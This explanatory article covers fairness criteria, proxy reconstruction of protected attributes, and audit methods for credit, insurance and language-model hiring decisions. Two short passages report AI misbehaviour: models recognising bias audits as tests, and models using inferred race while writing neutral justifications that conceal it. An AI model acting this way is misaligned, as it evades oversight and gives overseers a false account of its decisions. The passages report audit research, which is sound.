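This rule approves 71% of repayers and 27% of defaulters in both groups, and it is 71.9% accurate. If only 80% of each group lived in its own district, the best rule would be 68.3% accurate. If everyone did, the best rule would be rule two with "district" in place of "group", and it would be 75% accurate.

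In that last case the district reveals the group exactly, the extreme form of the reconstruction that Lipton and colleagues describe. They add that training-only methods give developers an incentive to include features that predict the attribute but not the outcome. The district is such a feature. It does not improve the lender's predictions within either group, but it raises accuracy under equalised odds from 60% to 71.9%.

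Partial recovery creates a problem that rule two doesn't have. One in ten members of group 2 lives in district 1, and those with middle incomes are denied loans solely because of the group their neighbours belong to. Members of group 2 with the same income in district 2 get loans.

### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores the attribute at decision time can be more accurate than group-specific thresholds with the same approval rates. Once the lender has decided what share of each group to approve, the most accurate choice is to approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, which means setting one cutoff per group. A rule that approves the same shares but different people must replace some of these people with others less likely to repay. The proof assumes that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying, given their features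 and group, and that these chances vary continuously.

The most accurate way to equalise false positive rates, one of the two conditions of equalised odds, also uses one cutoff per group. Lipton and colleagues note that their results don't directly apply to equal opportunity, but Zeng and colleagues derive the most accurate rules for equal opportunity and equalised odds, including when the attribute is unavailable at decision time. Under any criterion, letting a lender read the attribute can't lower the best accuracy available, because the lender can still ignore the attribute.

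To show how a training-only method behaves, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had hired on work experience alone. On average, women had 5 years of experience and men had 11, and women had longer hair. A model trained without a fairness constraint was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A model trained for equal hiring rates, using experience and hair length, hired women at 105% of the rate for men but was only 74% accurate. It rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because they had short hair and hired several less experienced men because they had long hair.

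Most of this loss of accuracy comes from equalising hiring rates when past hiring was so unequal, not from the use of hair. The simulation's formulas imply that separate experience cutoffs for women and men would equalise hiring rates at about 80% accuracy. Equalising the rates therefore accounts for about 16 of the 22 points lost, and the training-only method accounts for about 6. Separate cutoffs would also never lead to hiring a less experienced woman over a more experienced one.

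Lipton and colleagues accept that nobody would knowingly give a hiring model people's hair length. Their second test used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a US university. Women and men had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to refusals. They then trained one model normally and another to give women and men equal admission rates. In the test half of the data, the second model refused 43 applicants whom the first had admitted. Five of them were women whose other features, such as country and interests, resembled men's.

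Five people is a small number, and the bias was artificial. But the method harmed some of the women it was meant to help even though the other features in these data only weakly predicted sex. It could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% to at most 77.6% of men's, whereas separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy and almost 100% by losing less than one more point of accuracy. All these experiments used one training method, which only approximates the constraint, so better methods might narrow the gap, but they can't reverse it if the lender's estimates are good.

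### What networks learn from faces

Lohaus and colleagues looked for reconstruction in networks that classify photographs of celebrities. They took nine labels, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", and paired each as the target with each of the others as the protected attribute, for 72 pairings. For each pairing they trained networks at 12 strengths of the fairness penalty. They tested how well a simple classifier could predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer.

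In 71 of the 72 pairings, the protected attribute was easier to read when fairness training was stronger, and in 62 the relationship was statistically significant. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, accuracy at reading sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. The penalty was meant to make decisions independent of sex, and the networks evidently achieved this by separating women from men and treating them differently.

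Being able to read an attribute from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, so the researchers also compared each fairness-trained network with a substitute that explicitly adjusts an ordinary score according to the person's inferred sex. The substitute matched the original's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of the original did. The researchers then switched only the inferred sex in the substitute. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks, compared with about 7% when a network was retrained from a new random start.

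This is strong evidence that those networks reconstructed sex, but the researchers switched sex in the substitute, so the finding applies to the original only as far as the two agree. The result also did not hold for every target. When the target was "smiling", the penalty had reduced inequality only slightly and switching sex changed few decisions, so the researchers could not tell whether the network treated women and men differently. Photographs are also an extreme case, because a face reveals sex far more reliably than a loan application reveals race.

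The study by Lohaus and colleagues concerns equal approval rates, not equal error rates. So do the hiring and admissions experiments. Equalised odds lets approval rates differ when repayment rates do, so a network trained to satisfy it might need less information about group membership.

### The best rule for equalised odds

The closest result for equalised odds is a theorem in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (2024). Xian and Zhao show that the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds without using the attribute at decision time adjusts an ordinary prediction according to the applicant's probable group. The adjustment requires the probability of each combination of group and outcome, such as "belongs to group 1 and would repay", which the lender estimates from the other features.

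For the lender that knows income and district, with 90% of each group in its own district, the rule is to approve an applicant when this total is above zero:

P(repays) − P(defaults)

− 0.85 × P(group 1 and repays) − 1.32 × P(group 1 and defaults)

+ 1.71 × P(group 2 and repays) + 0.44 × P(group 2 and defaults)

The first line is what accuracy alone requires. The other two lower the total for people who probably belong to group 1 and raise it for people who probably belong to group 2. Here is the calculation for two applicants with middle incomes:

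| | Lives in district 1 | Lives in district 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 66% | 62% |
| Chance of belonging to group 1 | 86% | 7% |
| Accuracy part of the total | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Correction for probable group | −0.70 | +1.06 |
| Total | −0.38 | 1.30 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant in district 1 is slightly more likely to repay but doesn't get the loan. For people with high incomes in district 1 and people with low incomes in district 2, the total is exactly zero, and the lender has to draw lots.

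If the lender knew each applicant's group, it could use the same kind of formula, with the chance of belonging to group 1 always equal to 0% or 100%. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) makes this point about a general family of fair classifiers. Using the group directly and reconstructing it are therefore two versions of one calculation, with different degrees of certainty about the applicant's group.

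Xian and Zhao's theorem describes the best decisions but not how a model arrives at them. A model trained for equalised odds could make exactly the decisions in the table without computing anyone's probable group as a separate step. But if it is as accurate as possible, its decisions must be the same as if it had corrected for each person's probable group. The correction is zero only when the uncorrected predictor already has equal error rates, as rule one does.

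Xian and Zhao turned the theorem into a procedure and tested it on census, criminal justice and biographical data. Models with access to the attribute were always more accurate before correction. After correction, they also offered a better trade-off between accuracy and equality, except in some cases where Xian and Zhao required very small gaps. The procedure did better than reductions and adversarial training at low levels of inequality. On the larger census dataset, they limited the reductions method to 20 rounds because it ran slowly, which may partly explain its poor result there.

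The procedure depends on good estimates of group and outcome together, which are harder to make than estimates of repayment alone. Even if the estimates aren't the best possible, the procedure can equalise the true error rates, apart from sampling error, as long as they are calibrated. This means, for example, that 30% of the people given a 30% chance of being repayers in group 1 really are. The lender may still struggle to justify individual decisions, because a small change in the permitted gap can unpredictably change whether a particular person is accepted, according to evidence cited by Xian and Zhao.

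### Training on guessed groups

Many lenders, such as US car lenders, don't have applicants' race on file, so they can't use it in training. They can guess it from names and addresses and train on the guesses, but equal treatment of the guessed groups doesn't guarantee equal treatment of the real ones. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples for demographic parity.

The same thing can happen with equalised odds. If the lender assumed that everyone in district 1 belonged to group 1 and applied rule two, it would identify the group correctly for 90% of applicants. It would approve 77% of repayers in group 1 and 70% in group 2, along with 29% of defaulters in group 1 and 23% in group 2. The rule in the earlier table avoids these gaps because it allows for the 10% of people who live in the other group's district. The lender needs some data on people's true groups to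 work out that allowance.

Guesses can also hide the remaining gap. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when auditors put guessed race into a regression, the estimated disparities shrink towards the majority group, even if most of the guesses are right. A lender relying on these estimates could stop correcting its model too early.

*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) proposes finding an unprotected attribute across which the model performs very unequally, then training the model to perform equally across it. This method does not require guessing the protected attribute, but the protected groups benefit fully only if the two attributes are fully correlated. In the example, this would mean equalising error rates between districts and hoping that the districts match the groups.

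### Features that track the target

A lender can avoid reconstruction if it finds features that are equally informative about repayment in every group, as the repayment records in rule one are. Such features are rare, but any accurate predictor limits how far error rates can differ between groups. If a rule approves at least 95% of repayers and at most 5% of defaulters in every group, neither error rate can differ between groups by more than 5 points, however strongly the features are related to race. If a rule approves only 60% of repayers overall, the difference could be much larger.

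A lender can distinguish a better feature from a mere proxy by checking whether it improves predictions within each group, as the repayment record does and the district doesn't. Even a feature that passes this check can leave error rates unequal, as income does in scenario II. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, suggest that data on how people drive could make sex superfluous for predicting car insurance claims. Even then, error rates would differ if women and men drove differently, because how carefully people drive doesn't fully determine whether they have an accident.

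### Averaging the attribute out

Insurers have a different method for keeping an attribute out of their decisions. EU law has barred them from charging women and men different premiums since *Test-Achats*, but an insurer that simply ignores sex may still infer it from other features. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a formula that prevents this, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) calls their work seminal. The insurer first models claims using sex along with everything else. It then calculates what each customer would pay as a woman and as a man, and charges everyone a weighted average of the two:

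price for features x = Σ (expected claims for x and group a) × P(a)

The weights P(a) are the same for every customer and are usually each group's share of all customers. A model that does not take sex as an input implicitly uses P(a | x) instead, the share of each sex among customers with the same features, which is how it infers sex.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented data on 589 units of health insurance, which we can treat as 589 people who make at most one claim each:

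| | Women: claims / people | Men: claims / people | Claim rate ignoring sex | Discrimination-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 | 4 / 24 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 | 48 / 301 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Women claim more often than men whether or not they smoke, and 85% of the smokers are women. When the insurer ignores sex, smokers pay 30% more than non-smokers, partly because they smoke and partly because most of them are women. The formula removes the part due to sex, and the difference falls to 9%.

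The adjustment does not make error rates more equal. Suppose the insurer requires a medical examination from anyone whose rate is above 0.19. Smokers are above this threshold and non-smokers below it, both before and after the adjustment. So the insurer examines 53% of the women who will claim but only 8% of the men who will. Among people who won't claim, it examines 50% of women and 7% of men. The adjustment made the price of smoking more accurate, but half of the women smoke and few of the men do, so any rule that singles out smokers will treat female claimants differently from male claimants.

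The same happens with the 400 loan applicants. Averaging each income band's repayment chances over the two groups gives 86% for high incomes, 64% for middle incomes and 29% for low incomes. A lender that approved everyone with a chance above 50% would approve high- and middle-income applicants in both groups, which is the original rule with its unequal error rates.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, found it "puzzling" that a price without proxy discrimination could violate equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity together. Their 2024 paper treats avoiding proxy discrimination and satisfying these criteria as different aims in general. It also gives an example of the reverse, in which the insurer subtracts the protected attribute from another feature, and the resulting price satisfies all three criteria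 even though it uses the attribute directly. The criteria don't conflict with each other in this example because claims are unrelated to the attribute.

To equalise error rates without reading the attribute, a lender usually has to correct for each applicant's probable group. Discrimination-free pricing rules out this correction, because it requires the price to stay the same if the link between the features and the group changes. A lender can therefore rarely meet both aims with the same data, unless it has features like those in rule one.

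Averaging out the attribute gives different results in the two scenarios that Hardt and colleagues constructed. In scenario I, the average depends only on the financial record, so it ranks applicants exactly as the equalised-odds score does. In scenario II, it depends only on income and ranks them as the most accurate score does. The results can differ because the lender specifies which column is a measured feature.

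The method has drawbacks. In another simulation by Lindholm and colleagues, the mean squared error of the price was 100 with sex as an input, 197 when the insurer ignored sex and 218 after averaging. Total premiums can also fall short of claims. In the smoking example they would cover 110.8 of the 112 claims, though the insurer can fix this by weighting women at 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%. The formula fails where a combination of features doesn't exist. For example, an insurer that uses education as a feature can't calculate what a graduate of a women's college would pay as a man.

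Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study what happens when an insurer also wants to limit differences between groups. It can merge price classes so that women and men are spread more evenly across them, or move money between classes. Beyond a certain point, either step moves premiums further from individual risk, by an amount that depends on how the groups are distributed across the classes.

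Like training for equal error rates, discrimination-free pricing needs data on the attribute. The insurer doesn't have to ask a new customer's sex to quote a price, but it must know the sex of enough past customers to model claims for women and men separately. Lindholm and colleagues regard this requirement as one of the method's most serious practical problems, especially for ethnicity, which insurers often don't record. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method for insurers that hold the attribute only in a privacy-protected form.

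## How to test whether the attribute was used

Outcome data cannot show whether a lender followed rule one or rule two, or which scenario produced a score. People with more access can often find out. Anyone who can apply for a loan can submit matched applications and compare the lender's answers. A regulator can demand documents, data and code, and an auditor who has the model can alter what it computes. When nobody is supposed to see the attribute, cryptography still allows a limited check.

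| Access | Method | Use it can detect | Use it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting cases | Input-switch test | Direct use, and reconstruction from the signal that the tester switches | Reconstruction from other signals, and training-only use |
| Documents, data and code | Review of inputs and code, regression on past decisions | Direct use, and training-only use if the training code is available | Reconstruction, and inputs that someone else computed from the attribute |
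| The model's internal state | Probes, explanations and edits | Reconstruction, if an edit changes decisions | Reconstruction in a form that the probe cannot read |
| Encrypted attributes | Certification of outcomes | None | All three kinds |

### Switching the attribute

In an input-switch test, the investigator submits the same case twice, changing only the protected attribute or a signal of it. If the decision changes, and the system does not decide at random, it used whatever the investigator changed.

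Suppose the application form asks for each applicant's group. Under rule one, switching the answer changes no decisions. Under rule two, it changes 110 of the 400, because the 45 middle-income applicants in group 1 would get loans and the 65 in group 2 would lose them. The rules have identical error rates, but a few middle-income test cases are enough to tell them apart.

The test also separates the two scenarios that Hardt and colleagues constructed. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0. The investigator switches each applicant's group but leaves the measured feature alone, which is the financial record in scenario I and income in scenario II. The share of decisions that change is:

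| | Lender uses R* | Lender uses R̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario I | 48% | 0% |
| Scenario II | 0% | 22% |

In scenario I, R* adds a point to the record for group 1 and subtracts one for group 2, so group membership determines the decision for anyone whose record is between −1 and 1. In scenario II, R̃ makes the opposite correction to income, so group membership determines the decision for anyone whose income is between −1 and 1.

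The switch test can show whether the lender's system used the attribute because it is an experiment on that system. The investigator changes the group on one application, leaves the rest of it alone and runs the system again. An observational criterion depends on recorded data, in which each applicant appears once, with one group, and the lender's unlabelled spreadsheet fits both scenarios.

### From employers to language models

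Switch tests on language models follow the design of a field experiment with employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a very White-sounding or very African American-sounding name, so the names were unrelated to the candidates' qualifications. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Names can also suggest social class, but they found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names.

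Baumann and Rumberger mistakenly call this kind of test "the observational approach", credit it to Hardt and colleagues, and give the résumé study as a good example. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names themselves, whereas the criteria in Hardt and colleagues' paper are applied to data as observed and do not depend on how the predictor works. The mistake matters in practice because a lender's rule can pass one check and fail the other, as rule two and the race-blind rule for credit scores both do.

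Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for 6,006 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to one profile at a time. The models ran at the setting that makes their answers as repeatable as possible.

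GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave yes answers 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. The gap among the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study was about 3.2 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak once we allow for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave well reversed the gap, but they did not test this. A gap in either direction is evidence that the model used the racial signal in the names.

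An average gap understates how often the name mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, and the average reflects only the difference between those counts. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 15% of pairs. Some of these changes in answer may be due to the particular names rather than race. Switching between two names from the same group would show how many, but the study has no such baseline.

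### How a switch test goes wrong

A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The average gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a gap much above half a point.

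Disparities of known size were planted in the triage rankings to check that the test could detect them. The test estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. A lender's auditor can do the same by adding a known penalty for one group to a copy of the system and checking whether the test finds it.

A model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names of different races, the models always declared a tie. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show how the models treat race in particular. The models described such a request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked what it was for. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of applications that varied in quality, with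 each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and each place on the list. Models rarely described these as fairness tests unless the question offered that answer.

False alarms are also possible. The first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least about as large as that of any group of names. An auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this for discrimination. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the comparison between Black and White names by 0.32, but the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. The shift fell to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications.

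A switch test should also use the prompts and documents that the real system uses, because the setting can change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no difference between groups with simple hiring prompts that warned against bias. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

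Finally, the tester may change the wrong signal. A test that changes only the name leaves any clues to identity in the rest of the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, a 2026 audit, cites evidence that nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details.

The same happens with the lender that uses income and district. Switching the group on the form changes nothing, because the system doesn't read it. Moving a middle-income applicant from district 1 to district 2 turns a refusal into an approval. This is good evidence of reconstruction because district doesn't help to predict repayment within either group. If it did, perhaps because floods in one district caused defaults, the same result would have an innocent explanation. A lender always has an innocent reason to use income, so switching income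 cannot show whether the lender uses it as a proxy.

### What a regulator could learn about the Apple Card

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, soon raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

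Comparing spouses is a poor switch test because they can differ in more than sex. Many of the spouses who complained had different credit scores, and some had very different credit histories. In some couples, for instance, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

The department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank intentionally judged women and men by different standards. The bank also had a programme for keeping prohibited characteristics out of its lending policy and statistical model. For each complainant, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income, debt and missed payments. The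 department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no unlawful discrimination of either kind.

This is fairly strong evidence against direct use, since a rule that treated women differently would probably have left traces in the policies, the model's documentation or the data. It is weaker evidence against reconstruction, because the report describes no test of whether the model inferred sex from other features and mentions no code review. The bank also supplied the explanations of individual decisions, and explanations or samples that an audited party supplies can mislead.

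The department's statistical evidence came from a regression, which compares the outcomes of women and men who have the same values on other variables. A similar comparison of the 400 loan applicants reveals the direct use of group under rule two, because the lender approves every middle-income applicant in group 2 and none in group 1.

Under rule one, the result depends on having the right variables. Suppose that the investigator has applicants' incomes but not the repayment records the lender used, and that those records are unrelated to income among people with the same outcome and group. Among low-income applicants, the lender approves 45% of group 1 and 34% of group 2, so the lender appears to use group membership when it doesn't. Adding the repayment record to the regression removes the difference.

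Adding a proxy to the regression can hide reconstruction of the protected attribute in the same way. If the lender uses income and district, people with the same values for both get the same treatment whatever their group. A regression that includes both then shows no group effect, even if the lender chose the district only because it reveals the group.

The Apple Card report doesn't list the variables in its regression or give the results, so readers can't check for either problem. It also doesn't explain how the department determined applicants' sex, which US card issuers generally may not ask about. If investigators guessed it from first names, wrong guesses would have made any real difference look smaller.

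The department warned that income, assets and credit history reflect past discrimination against women and minorities, so a lawful score can perpetuate inequality. Its report also did not compare error rates. Women who would have repaid may have had more trouble getting a card than men who would have repaid, even if the bank judged everyone by the same formula.

### What code can and can't settle

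Anyone who reads the code for rule two can see that it has to look up each applicant's group before choosing a cutoff, whereas the code for rule one reads only the repayment record. The two scenarios can also be told apart by their code, because the program for R* adds the group to a financial record in scenario I and reads only income in scenario II. If the group was used only in training, the finished program's list of inputs would not show it, but an investigator who can also see the training code could find a penalty for differences between groups.

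Reading a program's code shows which variables it uses, but not how someone else calculated them. Suppose a data supplier sends the lender a column called "sufficient income". The supplier marks high incomes as sufficient in group 1, and high and middle incomes as sufficient in group 2. The lender's program approves everyone with a "yes" in that column. It never reads the group, yet it makes the same decisions as rule two. In scenario I, a supplier could also send an "adjusted financial record" that already includes the points for group membership. A switch test on the lender's program alone would also miss the supplier's use of the group, because the column would stay the same when the group was switched.

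An investigator can catch this by tracing each column back to its source. Here, checking the entries against payslips would show that people with the same income got different entries depending on their group. The investigator should also rerun past applications and compare the results with the lender's records, to check that the code under review is the code that made the decisions.

### Reading the group from explanations

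Reconstruction is harder to find in code, because a large model may spread it over many features or millions of internal numbers. One approach is to look for the group in explanations of the model's decisions. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose an "Equal Treatment Inspector", which uses Shapley values. These divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. For a model that adds up independent features with fixed weights, the formula is:

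contribution of a feature = its weight × (the person's value − the average value)

The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for many people whose group is known.
2. Train a second model, the inspector, to guess each person's group from the contributions.
3. Test the inspector on new people. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means it is guessing.

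Mougan and colleagues count an AUC reliably different from 0.5 as unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026) agrees in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writing that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently".

That conclusion is too strong if "treating differently" means using the attribute. Under rule one, only the repayment record contributes to the decision. A good record is more common in group 1 (65%) than in group 2 (45%), so the inspector gets an AUC of 0.60. Rule one therefore fails, although it treats everyone with the same record alike. Mougan and colleagues prove that any model whose predictions are distributed differently in the two groups must fail, because the contributions add up to the prediction. Rule two therefore also fails, as do R* and R̃ in both scenarios. Unlike the switch test, the inspector cannot tell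 any of these cases apart.

The inspector can also flag a model that satisfies demographic parity. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the model adds two features. One group tends to have a low first feature and a high second one, and the other group has the reverse, but the totals have the same distribution in both groups. The inspector can still distinguish the groups by the separate contributions of the two features. Mougan and colleagues treat this as a hidden violation, but the model applies the same sum to everyone without using group membership.

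The method is more useful for finding which proxies a model relies on. In a simulation with three features, only the third was related to the group. When the outcome depended on all three, the inspector detected the group. When the outcome depended only on the first two, the trained model did not use the third and the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, whereas a test of the raw features gave a false positive. In US census data on income, the model's explanations revealed people's race much more through education than through hours worked. An investigator could then check whether education predicts income within each racial group. For the lender in the earlier example, the method would identify the district, which fails that check.

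### Reading the group from the model's internal state

An auditor can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Lohaus and colleagues did this with their face-image networks. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the attribute, because the test cases may rarely mention it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, a 2026 paper, describes a probe for gender that had an AUC of 0.70 on a realistic set of sentences, most of which did not mention any demographic attribute. On a smaller sample with fewer such mentions, the same probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.55, which was statistically no better than guessing. An auditor can check whether a probe failed for this reason by testing it on cases that state the attribute plainly.

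A probe that successfully predicts the attribute from the score doesn't show that the attribute affected the decision. Guessing "group 1" for everyone with a positive R* is right 92% of the time in both scenarios, but R* uses the group only in scenario I. In scenario II, the score reveals the group because incomes differ between the groups.

Language models can also hold information that makes little difference to their answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a 2026 study of demographic identity in a language model, found that replacing the entire identity in the prompt hardly changed the opinions the model predicted. In one version of the model, the change amounted to 3.9% of its total error. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, another 2026 paper, argues that even if a model associates a surname with an elite university, that association alone does not show whether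 the model will favour the surname in a later decision.

To test for use, the investigator has to run a switch test inside the model, changing the internal information to see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks ran language models on artificial cases with different races and genders, and averaged the models' internal numbers for each group. They used the differences between the groups' averages to find one direction for race and another for gender. As a model then read real résumés, they moved its internal state along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5 in every case, and usually to less than 1.

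They also tested whether the models would infer race from other details. They removed identifying details from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White university, such as Georgetown. The choice of college changed the models' decisions. The difference could have reflected the colleges' prestige, but moving the models to the midpoint along the direction for race greatly reduced it, even though that direction came from separate cases. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. The reasoning the models wrote before deciding contained neutral justifications and no sign that they had used race.

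*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, a 2026 study, applies the same logic to images of people whose gender is unclear. Its first results showed only that the model contained a gender signal. Removing that signal at one layer shifted the model's answers about gender for all four occupations tested, so the signal helped produce those answers.

An edit can also wrongly suggest that the lender used the group. In scenario II, income reveals the group so well that removing everything related to the group would also remove most of the information about income. Decisions would then change even though the lender had never used the group. Finding the direction from pairs of cases that differ only in group reduces this risk. So does comparing the edit with one of the same size in a random direction, which should have little effect.

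If the edit changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information. The investigator can rerun the probe after the edit to see whether the attribute is still readable.

### Certification without seeing the attribute

Some checks require people's race or sex, which applicants may not want to reveal and lenders are often not allowed to collect. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) designed a system that lets a lender and a regulator check a model together without either seeing those attributes.

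Each person first splits the attribute into two numbers. Someone whose group is coded 1 picks a random number r, sends r to the regulator and sends 1 − r to the lender. The two numbers add up to the group code, but either one alone looks random because the arithmetic wraps round at a very large number. The regulator also receives the person's other features, and the lender supplies the model. Their computers then jointly calculate whether the model meets the chosen fairness criterion, and reveal nothing else. On five datasets with between 512 and 65,536 people, the calculation took less than a second on a laptop.

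The calculation also gives the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model, which doesn't reveal the model. An applicant who receives a suspicious decision can ask the regulator to check whether the certified model would have made it.

The certificate covers only outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the attribute was used. Kilbertus and colleagues tested a criterion based on the ratio of approval rates and expected a similar method to work for error rates. Under equalised odds, the counts from rules one and two would both pass. R̃ would pass in both scenarios, and R* would fail in both.

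The design makes it harder to use the attribute directly, because the model takes only the other features as inputs and the lender never sees the attribute in readable form. The lender therefore could not run rule two as written. But if applicants' districts revealed their groups exactly, the lender could use the district instead and still get a certificate for equal error rates.

The secrecy also depends on the lender and the regulator following the procedure and not pooling their numbers. The system can't stop a lender from using a different model after certification, and it detects the switch only if an applicant challenges a decision that the certified model would have made differently.

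## Judging use with causal assumptions

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a lender scores applicants on income alone and does not use race directly, reconstruct it from other data, or use it in training. Race may still have affected applicants' incomes, and therefore who gets a loan. To say whether this is discrimination, we need an account of what causes what and a judgement about which causes a lender may rely on, both of which causal fairness criteria require.

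### The Berkeley admissions data

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Most of the apparent bias disappeared in a department-by-department analysis that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published in 1975. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, 4 of the 85 departments showed bias against women and 6 showed bias against men.

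The six largest departments show how this can happen:

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

The first two departments admitted most of their applicants, and about half of the men applied to them, compared with only 7% of the women. We can adjust for this by assuming that men and women each applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, while keeping each department's admission rates for men and women the same. The six departments would then have admitted 39% of men and 43% of women.

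Whether the first comparison or the adjusted one is the right test of discrimination depends on how gender affected admission. A causal graph represents such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. Here there are two possible paths:

gender → department → decision

gender → decision

The adjusted figures are evidence about the second path, the direct effect of gender on the decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that this is the effect that matters in the Berkeley case. That is reasonable if women freely chose more competitive departments, but the table doesn't show why they applied where they did.

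### Which influences are acceptable?

Kilbertus and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general definition. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, as Pearl accepted the choice of department. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from the attribute to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable. Every influence of the attribute is therefore suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may require language skills, which a person's origin often affects.

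Their Theorem 1 shows that no observational criterion can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination is present in R*, the most accurate score, or in R̃, the most accurate score that satisfies equalised odds. This holds even if we know the joint distribution of the data and have agreed on the resolving variables. The proof uses the two scenarios that Hardt and colleagues constructed, which have identical distributions but different causal arrows.

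Once we know the arrows, the definition separates the scenarios. Suppose we accept income, X3, as resolving. In scenario II, R* depends on group only through income, so it exhibits no unresolved discrimination. In scenario I, R* adds points for group membership, and this influence doesn't pass through income. The verdict on R̃ also depends on whether we accept repayment itself as resolving:

| Score | Inputs | If only income is resolving | If income and repayment are resolving |
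|---|---|---|---|
| R*, scenario I | Group and financial record | Unresolved discrimination | Unresolved discrimination |
| R̃, scenario I | Financial record | Unresolved discrimination | None |
| R*, scenario II | Income | None | None |
| R̃, scenario II | Income and group | Unresolved discrimination | Unresolved discrimination |

Someone who accepts repayment as a resolving variable in scenario I thinks it is fair for one group to have better financial records if the only reason is that more of its members repay. If they accept both variables as resolving, the definition favours whichever score does not take the attribute as an input.

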